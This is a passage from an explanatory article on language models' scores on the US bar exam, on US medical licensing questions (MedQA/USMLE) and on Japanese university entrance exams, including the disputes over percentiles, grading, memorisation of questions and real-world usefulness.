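| MEE, points out of 120 | 60 | 84 |
| MPT, average mark out of 6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| MPT, points out of 80 | 37 | 56 |
| Total out of 400 | 213 | 297 |

OpenAI reports a score of 298 for GPT-4, which is what the model gets with its best MBE prompt. Using the average across MBE prompts gives 297. Either score passes in every UBE state. ChatGPT would have failed in all of them by at least 47 points.

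On the MBE, GPT-4 beat the average student in five of the seven subjects. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and scored below the average student in torts and constitutional law. Its essay marks ranged from 5.0 in evidence to 3.5 in civil procedure. One evidence question was about expert testimony, which a federal court admits only if it meets four conditions. GPT-4 discussed all four, while ChatGPT left one out and discussed an irrelevant rule. GPT-4 made mistakes on how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust. Like many law students, it also made mistakes on the rule against perpetuities, an old limit on how far into the future an owner can control property.

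The researchers had expected GPT-4 to find the performance test harder than the essays, because a model trained on real law would have to use only the law provided in the test file. They were "somewhat surprised" at the quality of its answers.

Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the written answers and compared them with good answers by real candidates, which state bars publish. They also sent samples to colleagues without saying who had written them, and the colleagues' marks were at least as high as their own.

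### Which candidates GPT-4 beat

The percentile has a much weaker basis than the score. The NCBE does not publish UBE percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites no source for its figure. Katz and colleagues mention the percentile only in a footnote, which refers to a chart from a recent exam. Their benchmark was the February 2019 Illinois exam, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, pointed out that law students normally take the exam in July, and that many of those who take it in February failed the previous summer. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Repeat candidates also do worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-timers. A percentile from February therefore compares GPT-4 with a weak group.

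Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the score of 298 for the sake of argument and compared it with the scores of three groups. For the July candidates, he used an Illinois chart from 2018. No such chart exists for first-timers, so he assumed their scores follow a normal distribution. He took its mean, 287.6, from NCBE data and calculated its spread from the pass rate of first-timers in New York. Finally, he removed scores below 270 to estimate how GPT-4 compares with people who qualify as lawyers.

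| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | MBE | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but the 45th percentile in its tables fits the rest of the calculation. About 62% of first-time test-takers score below GPT-4, and about 31% fail by scoring below 270. About 31% (62 − 31) therefore pass but score below GPT-4. Since 69% pass, that is 31/69, or 45%, of those who pass.

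The right row to use depends on what the percentile is for. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that first-time takers seemed the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. He acknowledges that the comparison with those who passed has a weakness, because candidates gain almost nothing professionally from points above the pass mark, so their scores do not necessarily show how well they could have done.

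Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion. They told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither reason addresses the repeat candidates. Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic, so the choice of years cannot explain the gap between the 90th and 68th percentiles. Katz and Bommarito promised to correct misunderstandings in the final paper. Its abstract includes GPT-4's score and the claim that it passes everywhere, but no percentile.

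The essay marks are open to more serious doubt. Martínez reran the MBE part 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He could not check the written parts this way because their marks depended on the graders' judgement. Official graders are trained and use a detailed list of the points each answer should contain. Before they start, they all mark the same 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues report no such list or training, and the first marking was not blind. The model answers they used were of limited help because the state that published them did not say what marks they had received.

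The points in the table also seem to be converted directly from GPT-4's written mark. Its 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and the 84 and 56 points are exactly 70% of the maximum. In a real exam, Martínez explains, examiners scale the written marks to have about the same average and spread as the MBE scores, so a 4.2 could have earned more or fewer points, depending on how the other candidates wrote.

Katz and colleagues concede that marking essays involves judgement, but doubt that their marks were far enough off to turn a pass into a fail. Martínez agrees that only wildly inaccurate marks could do that, since GPT-4 scored 28 points above the most common pass mark. GPT-4's rank is more sensitive to marking errors. If its written score were 9 points lower, it would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers on the written parts to the 24th.

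### How pass marks and percentiles create jumps

GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, a rise from 53% to 75% of the 400-point maximum. The increase looks more sudden in OpenAI's table, where it is a move from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and in headlines, where it is the difference between failing and passing.

A pass mark reduces the score to two values, pass or fail. If the mark is 270, a model that improves from 200 to 269 still fails, and one more point makes it pass. A chart of passes and fails would then show no progress for a long time, followed by a sudden change. Where that change appears depends on the state, since a score of 268 passes in New York but not in Arizona.

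A percentile stretches differences where many candidates score alike, as it did on the LSAT. If first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the usual measure of spread), the percentile of a score s is

P(s) = 100 × Φ((s − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Martínez's figures give μ = 287.6 and imply a σ of about 35. The curve rises fastest at the mean, where one extra point overtakes about 1.1% of the candidates. At GPT-3.5's score of 213, one extra point overtakes about 0.1%. A point is worth roughly ten times as much in the middle as it was where GPT-3.5 stood.

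Suppose that six invented models improve by exactly 20 points each time. The percentiles below come from Martínez's conversion table.

| Score | February candidates | First-timers | First-timers who passed | Result at 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 9 | 5 | 0 | fail |
| 250 | 26 | 15 | 0 | fail |
| 270 | 58 | 31 | 0 | pass |
| 290 | 85 | 53 | 31 | pass |
| 310 | 94 | 74 | 62 | pass |
| 330 | 99 | 88 | 83 | pass |

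Only the score column rises in a straight line. Compared with February candidates, the largest gain is 32 percentile points, between the second model and the third. Compared with those who passed, the first three models are all at percentile zero and the fourth is at 31. That column looks very much like the pattern Wei and colleagues described, with nothing at first and then a steep climb, but the zeros appear only because Martínez excluded every candidate who scored below 270.

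A percentile can jump even when the model has not changed. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the MBE questions and only told it to answer them, it got 70.9% right. With a detailed prompt and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Its scaled score rose from about 150 to 164, its percentile among first-time test-takers from the 64th to the 87th, and its percentile among those who passed from the 48th to the 82nd.

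All this affects how sudden the progress looks more than how large it was. The 85-point gain is more than twice the standard deviation of human scores, which would be a very large difference between two candidates. Martínez himself calls the improvement impressive, and his corrected percentiles still rise from the 2nd to the 62nd among first-time test-takers.

### Whether smaller models lacked the ability

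Katz and colleagues also gave the MBE to several older OpenAI models, and those results come closer to testing the 2022 definition. Three small models did no better than guessing, which would score 25%. Ada got 8.5%, Babbage 23.9% and Curie 22.8%. An early version of the much larger GPT-3 got 34.2%, text-davinci-003 got 45.1%, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%.

This resembles an emergent ability, because the small models score no better than chance and the large ones score above it. The last gain is also the largest, and it is measured in plain percentages, so it isn't exaggerated by a pass mark or human ranking. Katz and colleagues compared it to non-linear improvements on other tests. But the order of the models is not a measure of scale, because text-davinci-003 descends from a model for writing computer code and was trained differently from the early GPT-3, and the size of GPT-4 is secret.

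Ada's 8.5% is also too low to be explained by poor legal knowledge alone. A model that picked letters at random would get about 50 of the 200 questions right, and Ada got 17. It probably often failed to give a usable answer.

In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) gave the questions from the GPT-4 study to two small open models from Meta, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The models had to name the area of law, choose an option and explain their choice, all in a set format. Llama 2 broke the format in 43% of its answers and Llama 3 in 30%. After the researchers trained them on 20 solved practice questions per subject, both models broke the format less than 5% of the time.

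Llama 3's average score rose from 35.8% to 52.5% after training on those 20 questions per subject. By a rough estimate, most of the improvement came from learning the answer format rather than law. About 70% of the untrained model's answers were readable, so if every unreadable answer counted as wrong, about 51% of the readable ones were already correct. Llama 2, which rose from 18.5% to 36.8% with more training, also seems to have gained more from learning the format than from learning law.

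### After GPT-4

The same experiment shows that by 2025 Llama 3, a model small enough to train on a single graphics processor, could score higher on average than ChatGPT had in the GPT-4 study. Its average was still below the human average of 67.5%, and only its best run, at 67%, came close. That run was the best of many combinations of prompt and settings on the same test, so it probably overstates the model's ability. Llama 3 had also been trained specifically for the exam, unlike GPT-4. But size alone does not determine how well a model answers these questions. Even before the extra training, Llama 3's average was slightly higher than that of the early GPT-3, which had more than twenty times as many parameters.

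Passing the old UBE is no longer an informative result for the large models of 2025 and 2026. GPT-4 had already cleared every state's pass mark, and a pass doesn't measure improvement beyond that. The multiple-choice score could still show improvement, but only a limited amount, because GPT-4 had already answered about four-fifths of the questions correctly when given worked examples.

A higher exam score would not show how well a model does a lawyer's work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that lawyers do not answer bar questions all day. Martínez adds that the UBE tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model knows the rules that a client's case depends on. GPT-4 did worse on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions, and he considers the essays closer to real practice. He also cites a 2023 study by Blair-Stanek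 and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse than the average student on law school exams.

Tests of everyday legal tasks in the same period were even less favourable. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024), a sceptical review of language models in legal practice, cites another study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who asked the best models of 2023 to find the text at a given line of a witness's testimony or in a given subsection of a contract. The models did very poorly, and the researchers compared them to "very sloppy paralegals". Mik also describes a live demonstration in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had GPT-4 calculate an invented couple's taxes from the text of the tax code, but the answer later turned out to be wrong.

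Mik goes further and argues that models trained only on text cannot understand or reason about law at all. The failures of 2023 models are weak evidence for a claim about all later ones. Her point about measurement has held up better. Many legal questions have several defensible answers, so they can't be marked against an answer key, and non-experts may not notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

The lookup tasks are so simple that no bar exam includes them. The best models of 2023 often could not find line 12 of a transcript, which anyone who has finished law school can do.

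## Medical licensing exams

Doctors in the United States must pass the three parts, or Steps, of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practise without supervision. Researchers have tested language models on much the same set of medical questions since 2020, so the scores cover a longer period than those for the bar exam. Several studies have looked at whether models with high scores also perform well in medical use.

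### The exam and the MedQA benchmark

| Step | Usual candidates | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | students after two years of medical school | basic science, such as how diseases and drugs work |
| Step 2 CK (Clinical Knowledge) | fourth-year students | diagnosis and treatment |
| Step 3 | doctors with at least half a year of further training | caring for patients without supervision |

Most of the exam is multiple choice. Step 3 also has 13 computer simulations, in which the candidate manages a patient's care. According to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, candidates typically must answer about 60% of the questions correctly to pass, though the share varies by Step and exam version.

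*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. One question describes a 57-year-old man whose right arm and leg have been weak for two months. The arm has wasted muscle and weak reflexes, and the leg is stiff. None of the answer options names his disease, so the candidate has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and then remember that a mutation in the gene SOD1 can cause it.

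The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions from real and mock exams that were free online, with 1,273 of them reserved for testing. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each question to leave four, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Their best system, which searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and used a language model to choose an answer, scored 36.7%.

### ChatGPT near the pass mark

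Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, used newer questions from an official June 2022 sample exam. Most of the researchers worked at AnsibleHealth, an online clinic for lung patients. They removed the questions with pictures, which left about 350, and entered each in a new chat. They tried the questions in three formats: without the answer options, exactly as printed, and with a request to justify every choice. Two physicians independently marked the answers as right, wrong or indeterminate, and a third settled their disagreements.

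In the table, the first figure leaves out the indeterminate answers and the second counts them as wrong.

| Format | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No options shown | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
| As printed | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| With justification | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold for all three exams". Six of the nine scores that exclude indeterminate answers are above 60%, but only one of the scores that include them is. The scores that include them are the fairer comparison, because a human candidate can't have unclear answers excluded, and by that standard ChatGPT mostly fell short. On Step 1 as printed, about a third of its answers were indeterminate.

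The result also depended on the source of the questions. In another early test, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, ChatGPT scored 64.4% on free official questions for Step 1 and 57.8% on those for Step 2, but only 44% and 42% on questions from a commercial study service.

Kung and colleagues still called the result "surprising and impressive", because they believed no earlier experiment had reached the passing range. Without any specialised medical training, ChatGPT also outperformed PubMedGPT, a model trained only on biomedical literature, which had scored 50.3% on MedQA's older questions. The researchers suggested that general web text might have helped, since patient leaflets and drug labels make firmer statements than research papers. If so, ChatGPT's training data included plenty of relevant medical text, although nobody had put it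 there to help the model pass this exam.

### GPT-4 well above it

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 in the month of its release. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and one at OpenAI. They used the same official sample exam and 2,173 official self-assessment questions that candidates have to buy. Each prompt gave a question and its options, with or without five solved examples, and the models replied with a single letter. A setting in OpenAI's software made the valid letters more likely, which largely eliminated indeterminate answers.

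These are the percentages of correct answers with five examples.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, Step 1 | 54.2 | 85.2 |
| Self-assessment, Step 2 | 52.8 | 89.5 |
| Self-assessment, Step 3 | 53.4 | 83.5 |
| Sample exam, Step 1 | 52.1 | 85.7 |
| Sample exam, Step 2 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| Sample exam, Step 3 | 65.0 | 90.7 |

GPT-4 averaged 86.7% on each set with examples in the prompt and about 84% without them. It reached these scores without writing out any reasoning, and a basic chain-of-thought prompt did not improve them. Its confidence was also better calibrated than GPT-3.5's. Among chosen answers given a probability of about 96%, GPT-4's were right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55%.

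About one in seven self-assessment questions referred to a picture or chart that this version of GPT-4 could not see, but it still answered 69.8% of them correctly. One question refers to a photograph of the esophagus of a man who has had heartburn for ten years. GPT-4 answered correctly by picking the most common cause of heartburn, using only the man's history. Good exam technique therefore accounts for some of the score.

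The researchers also tested GPT-4's base model, which generally scored three to five points higher than the released model, so post-training seems to have slightly lowered GPT-4's scores on medical questions. OpenAI had found almost no difference between the two models on its own selection of exams. Both findings support the view that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came from pre-training.

GPT-4 passed the multiple-choice part of the exam, but Nori and colleagues did not test it on the Step 3 simulations.

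### A climb that crossed the pass mark

The table lists MedQA scores by date. The first score comes from Jin and colleagues, and the PubMedGPT score comes from Kung and colleagues. The scores for two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and Codex, come from *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2022. Nori and colleagues quote those scores and the ones for Google's Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM. The later scores come from *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025), *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA*, and *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested 14 models in September 2026.

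| Date | Model | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Jin and colleagues' best system | textbook search | 36.7 |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | no examples | 46.0 |
| 2022 | PubMedGPT | trained on biomedical text | 50.3 |
| 2022 | Codex | 100 chains of thought combined | 60.2 |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | a few examples | 60.3 |
| 2022 | Med-PaLM | medical prompts, several chains of thought combined | 67.2 |
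| February 2023 | ChatGPT | USMLE sample exam instead of MedQA, unclear answers left out | 56–61 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | five examples | 53.6 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | five examples | 81.4 |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Google's medical model | 86.5 |
| 2024 | o1 | Vals AI's test | 96.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | two separate studies | 95.6 and 95.8 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Vals AI's test | 96.4 |
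| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus | same prompt for all models | 94.7 |

Scores rose 28 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 under identical conditions, but the wider series of models looks more like a fast climb than a sudden jump. Med-PaLM's 67.2% is about halfway between those two models' scores, and earlier models had already gone from 37% to 60% in two years. Codex reached the pass mark by a fraction of a point, and only by combining a hundred attempts at each question. As with the bar exam, the change looks more abrupt when results are reported as pass or fail than when they are reported as marks.

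Test conditions vary too much for small differences in score to be meaningful. GPT-4o scored 88.8% in one of the two GPT-5 studies and 91.0% in the other. Nananukul and Kejriwal, like other writers, list GPT-4 at 86.1%, but in Nori and colleagues' tables that is the base model's score.

The series also does not show how the ability depends on scale. Developers have not published the sizes of most of these models, and even the weakest scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the ability had appeared before the series began. The known sizes explain little of the variation in scores. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 67.5% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, more than Flan-PaLM had scored with 540 billion. Qwen 3.5, a 2026 model with 9 billion, scored 91.9%.

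Since 2024, the best scores on MedQA's American questions have stayed around 95% or 96%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the results have levelled off. Four leading models of 2025 did about as well on the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025, scoring between 95.6% and 97.2%, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*.

### Whether the models remembered the questions

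MedQA's questions were on the web before most of these models existed, so the models may have seen them in training. Kung and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions published after the cutoff for ChatGPT's training data, and they searched Google to confirm that a random selection had not appeared earlier.

Nori and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's training data, so they tested whether it had memorized questions by prompting it to reproduce them. They measured how closely the output matched the original using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They checked the method on SQuAD 2.0, a well-known public set of reading questions, and GPT-4 reproduced 17% of those with 99% overlap. It did not reproduce any USMLE question with even 50% overlap.

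A close match between a model's output and a text is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text. But a model may have memorised the answer to a question without being able to reproduce the question, so the lack of a match proves little. A stronger argument against memorisation is that the official questions were behind a paywall, though this doesn't apply to MedQA.

Nananukul and Kejriwal used a different test on MedQA and two similar benchmarks, showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9%. The models may have inferred some of the questions rather than recalled them, since a list of four rare diseases reveals a lot about the question.

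All twelve models in this comparison did better on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. Familiarity seems to help, though easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. But every model also correctly answered many questions it could not reconstruct, and these made up between 56% and 71% of the total. Memorised questions could explain a few points of a 95% score, but probably not most of it.

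### Changing the questions

A model can also depend on a question's form without having memorised the question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The medical problem was unchanged, so a model that had worked out the original answer, which was no longer listed, should choose the new option.

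| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost much less accuracy than the others. Bedi and colleagues took the drops as a sign of pattern matching. But they did not give the altered questions to doctors, and people may also find it harder to reject every option than to recognise a right one.

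A larger test from September 2026 suggests that this weakness has shrunk, but that models still rarely choose "I don't know" when they should. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 questions based on MedQA, and it answered 82.7% correctly. For 162 of the questions, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer" because the question was defective or, in some cases, about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that option for only 8.6% of them. It answered about 93% of the remaining questions correctly, even though the correct answer to 115 of those was "None of the above".

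Removing the answer options altogether has a much bigger effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that average accuracy across their three multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their own answers. Some of that drop is due to questions that were written to be read with their options. Without them, "Which of the following is most likely associated with this disease?" may have a dozen defensible answers, but the judge accepted only the one in the key.

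### When patients ask the questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people get better medical guidance with a model than without one. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

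The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using models at choosing a response, and better at naming a condition.

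In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

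Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi likened the testing such systems need to clinical trials of new medicines.

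The participants were acting out written scenarios, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, which would help fill in the missing details. But the models' medical knowledge was not the limiting factor, so higher exam scores alone would not solve the problem. Doctors had similar trouble in an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite. Those with a language model did only marginally better on diagnosis problems than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

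### Difficult published cases

The best recent results are on hard cases from medical journals. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol 915 cases from DiagnosisArena, a collection that excludes cases language models solved easily. GPT-6 Sol chose the right diagnosis from four options 82.4% of the time. DiagnosisArena's makers had reported 61.9% for o1 on a slightly larger version.

GPT-6 Sol also correctly diagnosed 28 of 34 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, choosing from six possible diagnoses for each. In the journal's online polls on these cases, an average of 31.2% of readers' votes went to the correct diagnosis. The model did much better than this medically interested audience, but nobody checked who voted or how much effort they made. With only 34 cases, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 92%. Most of the cases appeared before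 its training data ended in April 2026, so the solutions may have been in that data.

These cases are closer to medical practice than exam questions are, but they still list the correct diagnosis among the options and supply the patient's history and test results. Doctors have to get that information from the patient first, and in Bean and colleagues' study, people often did not know which symptoms to mention.

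## University entrance exams in Japan, South Korea, China and India

MedQA's questions were online before most of the tested models existed, so researchers had to estimate how much of a score came from memory. National university entrance exams largely avoid this problem because examiners write a new paper every year, and a model whose training ended before exam day cannot have seen the questions. It may have seen many older papers, but human candidates practise on those too. Universities and exam authorities also publish candidates' scores, which allow a more reliable comparison than the disputed bar exam percentiles.

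Japan has the longest record, because researchers there started building a system for one of these exams in 2011, years before large language models existed.

### Getting into the University of Tokyo

Applicants to Japan's national universities first take a common test in January, marking their answers on machine-read sheets. About 464,000 people took it in 2026, according to *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), an analysis of the results by the educational publisher Obunsha. The University of Tokyo (Todai) then holds its own exam in late February, which requires mainly written answers. Candidates apply to one of six categories, three in the humanities and three in science. Science III, which leads to medicine, is the hardest to enter.

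The University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025), its official table of results, combines the two exams as follows:

total = 110 × (common test score ÷ 1,000) + score on the university's own exam.

The university's own exam is worth up to 440 points, so the maximum total is 550. These are the totals of the people it admitted in 2025.

| Category | Lowest | Average | Highest |
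|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities I | 336.3 | 359.7 | 438.5 |
| Humanities II | 332.2 | 355.8 | 418.4 |
| Humanities III | 321.9 | 344.1 | 420.0 |
| Science I | 321.0 | 348.9 | 444.1 |
| Science II | 313.2 | 333.3 | 423.9 |
| Science III | 368.7 | 395.3 | 473.1 |

A candidate can therefore enter most categories with about 60% of the points and make up for a low score in one subject with high scores in the others.

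### The Todai Robot project

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) began the Todai Robot project in 2011, hoping to reunite the field of artificial intelligence, which had been splintered since the 1980s. The project aimed to get a high score on the National Center Test, the forerunner of today's common test, by 2016 and to pass the University of Tokyo exam in 2021, according to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013).

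The "robot" was software that the researchers built for this purpose, with several systems for different parts of the exam, including mathematics, physics, English and history. They sometimes modified or annotated the questions before giving them to the systems, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a paper about an American project on school science exams. Some of the early results therefore reflect human help with understanding the questions.

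In November 2016 the software took a mock version of the Center Test, which the education company Benesse had written. It scored 525 out of 950, or 55%, as DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016) reports, while the University of Tokyo required at least 80%. Japanese schools usually express such results as a deviation score, which shows how far a candidate is from the average:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (x − μ)/σ,

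where x is the candidate's mark, μ the average mark and σ the standard deviation. The robot's deviation score was 57.1, or 0.71 standard deviations above the average. If the marks followed a bell curve, it beat about 76% of the candidates. The project's director, Noriko Arai, put the figure at 80% in a talk in 2017, according to Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017).

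The robot scored 14 points more than in 2015, but its deviation score fell slightly because the human candidates had also improved. It did much better in physics and worse in mathematics, according to *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016).

NII then stopped trying to pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam, after the team found that the software's ability to understand various exam questions was limited. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was not good at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". More textbooks would not have helped much, since the software already had a large database of them.

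Work on separate subjects continued, and the telecommunications company NTT, a participant in the project, built a system that scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the 2019 Center Test. That was a deviation score of 64.1, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*.

Because these attempts to pass an exam were deliberate, they are not examples of an unintended ability, but they show what specialists considered difficult in 2016. A general-purpose model not built for this exam reached the passing mark three years after the project's deadline.

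### LifePrompt's yearly tests

In 2023, Satoshi Endo, a University of Tokyo graduate, founded LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that helps businesses adopt AI. In *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*, a talk to Tokyo's education council, Endo (2025) listed the company's tests of AI on entrance exams. LifePrompt began with the common test in July 2023, added the University of Tokyo's own exam in March 2024, and has repeated both tests each year.

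In 2024, GPT-4 failed to reach the minimum passing score in any of the University of Tokyo's categories. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached it for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026), a report from the news agency Kyodo. A LifePrompt official quoted in Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) said instead that ChatGPT was outside the passing range "last year", which would be 2025. But the official also spoke of two years of progress and probably meant 2024. In October 2025, Endo told the education council that anyone could now cheaply hire a brain of University of Tokyo standard.

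In 2026, LifePrompt and the newspaper Nikkei tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.2 scored 503 out of 550 in the sciences, while the best human entrant scored 453. In the humanities it scored 452, and the best human scored 434. Its totals also exceeded the highest scores of 2024 and 2025 in every category, though the exams vary in difficulty each year. On Kyoto University's exams, GPT-5.2 scored 771 in law and 1,176 in medicine, while the best human entrants scored 734 and 1,098.

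Gemini scored 496 in the sciences and, according to VietNamNet's *ChatGPT vượt điểm thí sinh thật trong kỳ thi đầu vào* (2026), about 460 in the humanities, so it also beat the best human entrants. Claude passed in every category, including Science III.

GPT-5.2's scores varied widely between subjects. It got full marks in the mathematics paper for science applicants, over 90% in physics and chemistry, and about 90% in English. In world history it got 15 points out of 60 (25%), while Gemini got 80%. The graders said GPT-5.2 had the knowledge but connected it poorly, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), which summarises Nikkei's report. It also lost marks for exceeding the permitted length.

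GPT-5.2 would not have beaten the best human in the sciences without its higher mathematics score. If it had scored only 38 out of 120 in mathematics, as o1 had a year earlier, its total would have been 421, well above the lowest Science III score of 2025 but 32 points behind the best entrant of 2026.

### How far to trust the marks

Teachers from Kawai Juku, a large chain of cram schools, graded the written answers. They know the exam well, but the university did no marking, so their marks are estimates of what the official examiners would have given. The teachers probably knew that they were marking a machine's work, because their comments compared the models' answers with those of the year before, and the press reports mention no blind marking. LifePrompt benefits commercially from impressive results. After the 2026 test, Endo told Kyodo that companies needed to adopt AI with the next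 10 to 20 years in mind.

Contamination is less of a concern here. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, two months before the University of Tokyo exam, so the model could not have learned the paper in training. It could still have found answers online if it could search the web. LifePrompt blocked search engines during the common test, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*, but the reports on the University of Tokyo exam do not mention such a block. LifePrompt announced the University of Tokyo results two months after the exam.

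Nagase, the company behind the Toshin cram schools, gave the 2026 University of Tokyo second-stage exam to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the exam days, 25 and 26 February. It ran the tests as soon as the candidates had finished, because questions and answers spread online quickly. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026) reports that all three models scored over 80% in both the humanities and the sciences, and that Claude scored highest, at close to 90%.

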